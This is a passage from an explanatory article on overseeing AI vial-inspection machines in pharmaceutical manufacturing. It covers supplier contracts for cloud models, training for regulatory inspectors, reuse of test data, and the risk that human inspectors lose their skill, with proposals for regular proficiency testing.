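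Updates make the relationship with the supplier harder to manage, especially when the model runs on the supplier's servers. In its questions for the 2026 workshop, EMA asked how firms can vet suppliers, see their changes and carry out independent audits when the AI runs in the cloud. A contract can require the supplier to announce every change in advance and to provide someone to answer questions during an investigation. If the supplier refuses these terms, the model owner cannot do the job, and the firm should probably not use the model in critical work.

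Inspectors need training as well. Brendan Cuddy of EMA told O'Connell that a group of EU inspectors is drafting a training and competency curriculum for GMP inspectors. Existing courses cover topics from writing inspection reports to innovative technologies, and a joint programme lets trainees observe an inspection in another member state. ISPE's members have asked regulators to share the aide-memoires that guide inspectors. This would help honest firms prepare, but it would also help firms that want to appear ready only on the listed points.

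An inspector can find out a lot without knowing how to train a neural network. They can ask a reviewer which products the model must not inspect, and check the answer against the approved description. They can also ask how many times the firm has used its test data. If it has used them 20 times, a narrow pass on the last attempt is poor evidence that the model works. The draft would also require firms to keep the test data and, where relevant, the physical test objects, so an inspector could pick a few of the stored vials and watch the machine inspect them.

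### When people lose the skill to check

When a machine takes over a task, staff lose most of their practice at it. In the earlier example, a laboratory reads 10,000 plates a month, of which 200 have growth. With two readings per plate, each of four microbiologists makes 5,000 readings a month, and 2 percent of those plates have growth. If they review only the 490 plates that the machine flags, each sees about 120 a month, and 40 percent of those have growth. They then get very little practice at finding one faint colony in a stack of empty plates, the skill they would need to catch growth that the machine misses.

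Some evidence from medicine suggests that skill can fade this way. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced an AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of patients before the introduction and 22.4 percent after. The study was observational, so differences in patients or workload may explain part of the fall. Vial inspection is a different task, and any loss of skill there could be much larger or smaller.

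If inspectors lost skill, several controls would weaken at once. They check samples of the vials that the machine has accepted, decide the cases it leaves undecided, and label the photographs used to train its next version. Poor labels could do the most lasting damage, because the retrained model would learn from them.

A firm that uses an inspection machine needs enough skilled people to check the machine's work, but not enough inspectors to replace it. Paying dozens of people to stand by would remove much of the reason for buying the machine. If it breaks down, the firm can stop the line or hold the vials until someone repairs it.

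The easiest way for staff to keep their skill is to do real work that the machine has not sorted first. In the plate laboratory, a person should in any case read all 1,000 plates a month from the zone where vials stand open, which gives each of four microbiologists 250 unsorted plates. New recruits, who will never have read 5,000 plates a month, could also practise on archived photographs and on plates prepared with a single colony.

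Regular tests can show whether this is enough. Suppose a practised inspector finds 85 percent of the defective vials in a test kit. Every three months, the firm gives each inspector 50 defective vials mixed with good ones, and retrains anyone who finds fewer than 38. An inspector who still detects 85 percent has about a 3 percent chance of failing. One who has slipped to 70 percent has about a 78 percent chance of failing, and would very probably fail at least one of two consecutive tests. The firm should measure its inspectors' initial detection rate before the machine arrives, while they still do the job every day.
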